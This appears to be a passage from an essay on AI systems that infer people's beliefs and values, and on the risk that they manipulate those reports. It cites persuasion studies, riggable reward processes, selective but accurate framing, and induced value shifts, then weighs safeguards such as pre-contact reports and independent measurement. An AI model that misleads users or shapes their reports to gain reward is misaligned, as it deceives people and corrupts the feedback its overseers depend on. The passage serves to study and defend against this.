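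Even a real change of belief may not be an improvement. Across the groups in the study, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a 2025 study in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI also persuaded voters mainly by presenting facts and evidence. The paper reviews conflicting findings on whether tailoring messages to a person makes them much more persuasive, so it is unclear whether an AI that knows Ann well would influence her beliefs more.

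The AIs in Hackenburg's experiments had instructions to persuade. An AI that collects credences would have no such instructions, but training that rewards convenient answers could produce similar behaviour. Leake's epistemic state prior is meant to exclude deceptive hypotheses about the user, but it still relies on claims that the AI's earlier replies may have shaped.

### Using reports from before the AI arrived

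One defence is to use only probabilities that people stated before any contact with the AI. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent can't influence a goal written in an envelope an hour ago, but can influence one that someone will write an hour from now. Earlier reports are also the right ones for explaining earlier choices.

Probabilities that people reported earlier are often wrong for interpreting their later choices. Suppose Ann wrote "10%" for the chance that the footbridge would be closed this week. The AI then tells her, truthfully, that the river has flooded it, and she walks the long way round. If the AI relied on her 10%, it might conclude that she enjoys long walks. It needs the belief she acted on to explain her choice, even though it caused that belief. But it should decide what to aim for using something it couldn't have influenced. Otherwise, it could gain by telling her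 that the bridge is closed when it isn't.

As a general remedy, Armstrong and colleagues ask what would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. For Ann, we could ask what she would have said after hearing about the flood from a neighbour. This allows her to learn, but the AI has to estimate an answer that nobody can check. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, people therefore have to settle a great deal in advance and give up some of the chance to correct it later.

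A short online post, *Oracle AI*, suggests letting an AI change people's beliefs only by making them more accurate, while leaving their values almost unchanged. This would require a reliable way to tell beliefs from values, which the reports were supposed to provide. An AI could also mislead Ann with accurate statements, for example by mentioning every accident on the footbridge and none on the road. Values also change over time, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people who judge the same event differently as their values shift. It shows that existing training methods may reward an AI for causing questionable shifts. The AI can learn from an old report what Ann used to believe, but not whether it should serve the values she had then or the ones she has now.

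A more modest safeguard is to have a separate system, whose score doesn't depend on the answers, ask Ann for her credences before and after she talks to the AI. The difference would show how much her credences changed, but not whether she had learned something or been misled. Comparing her with people who read the same facts elsewhere would help tell which, but only on average. The comparison would also miss any influence from earlier conversations with other AIs, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.
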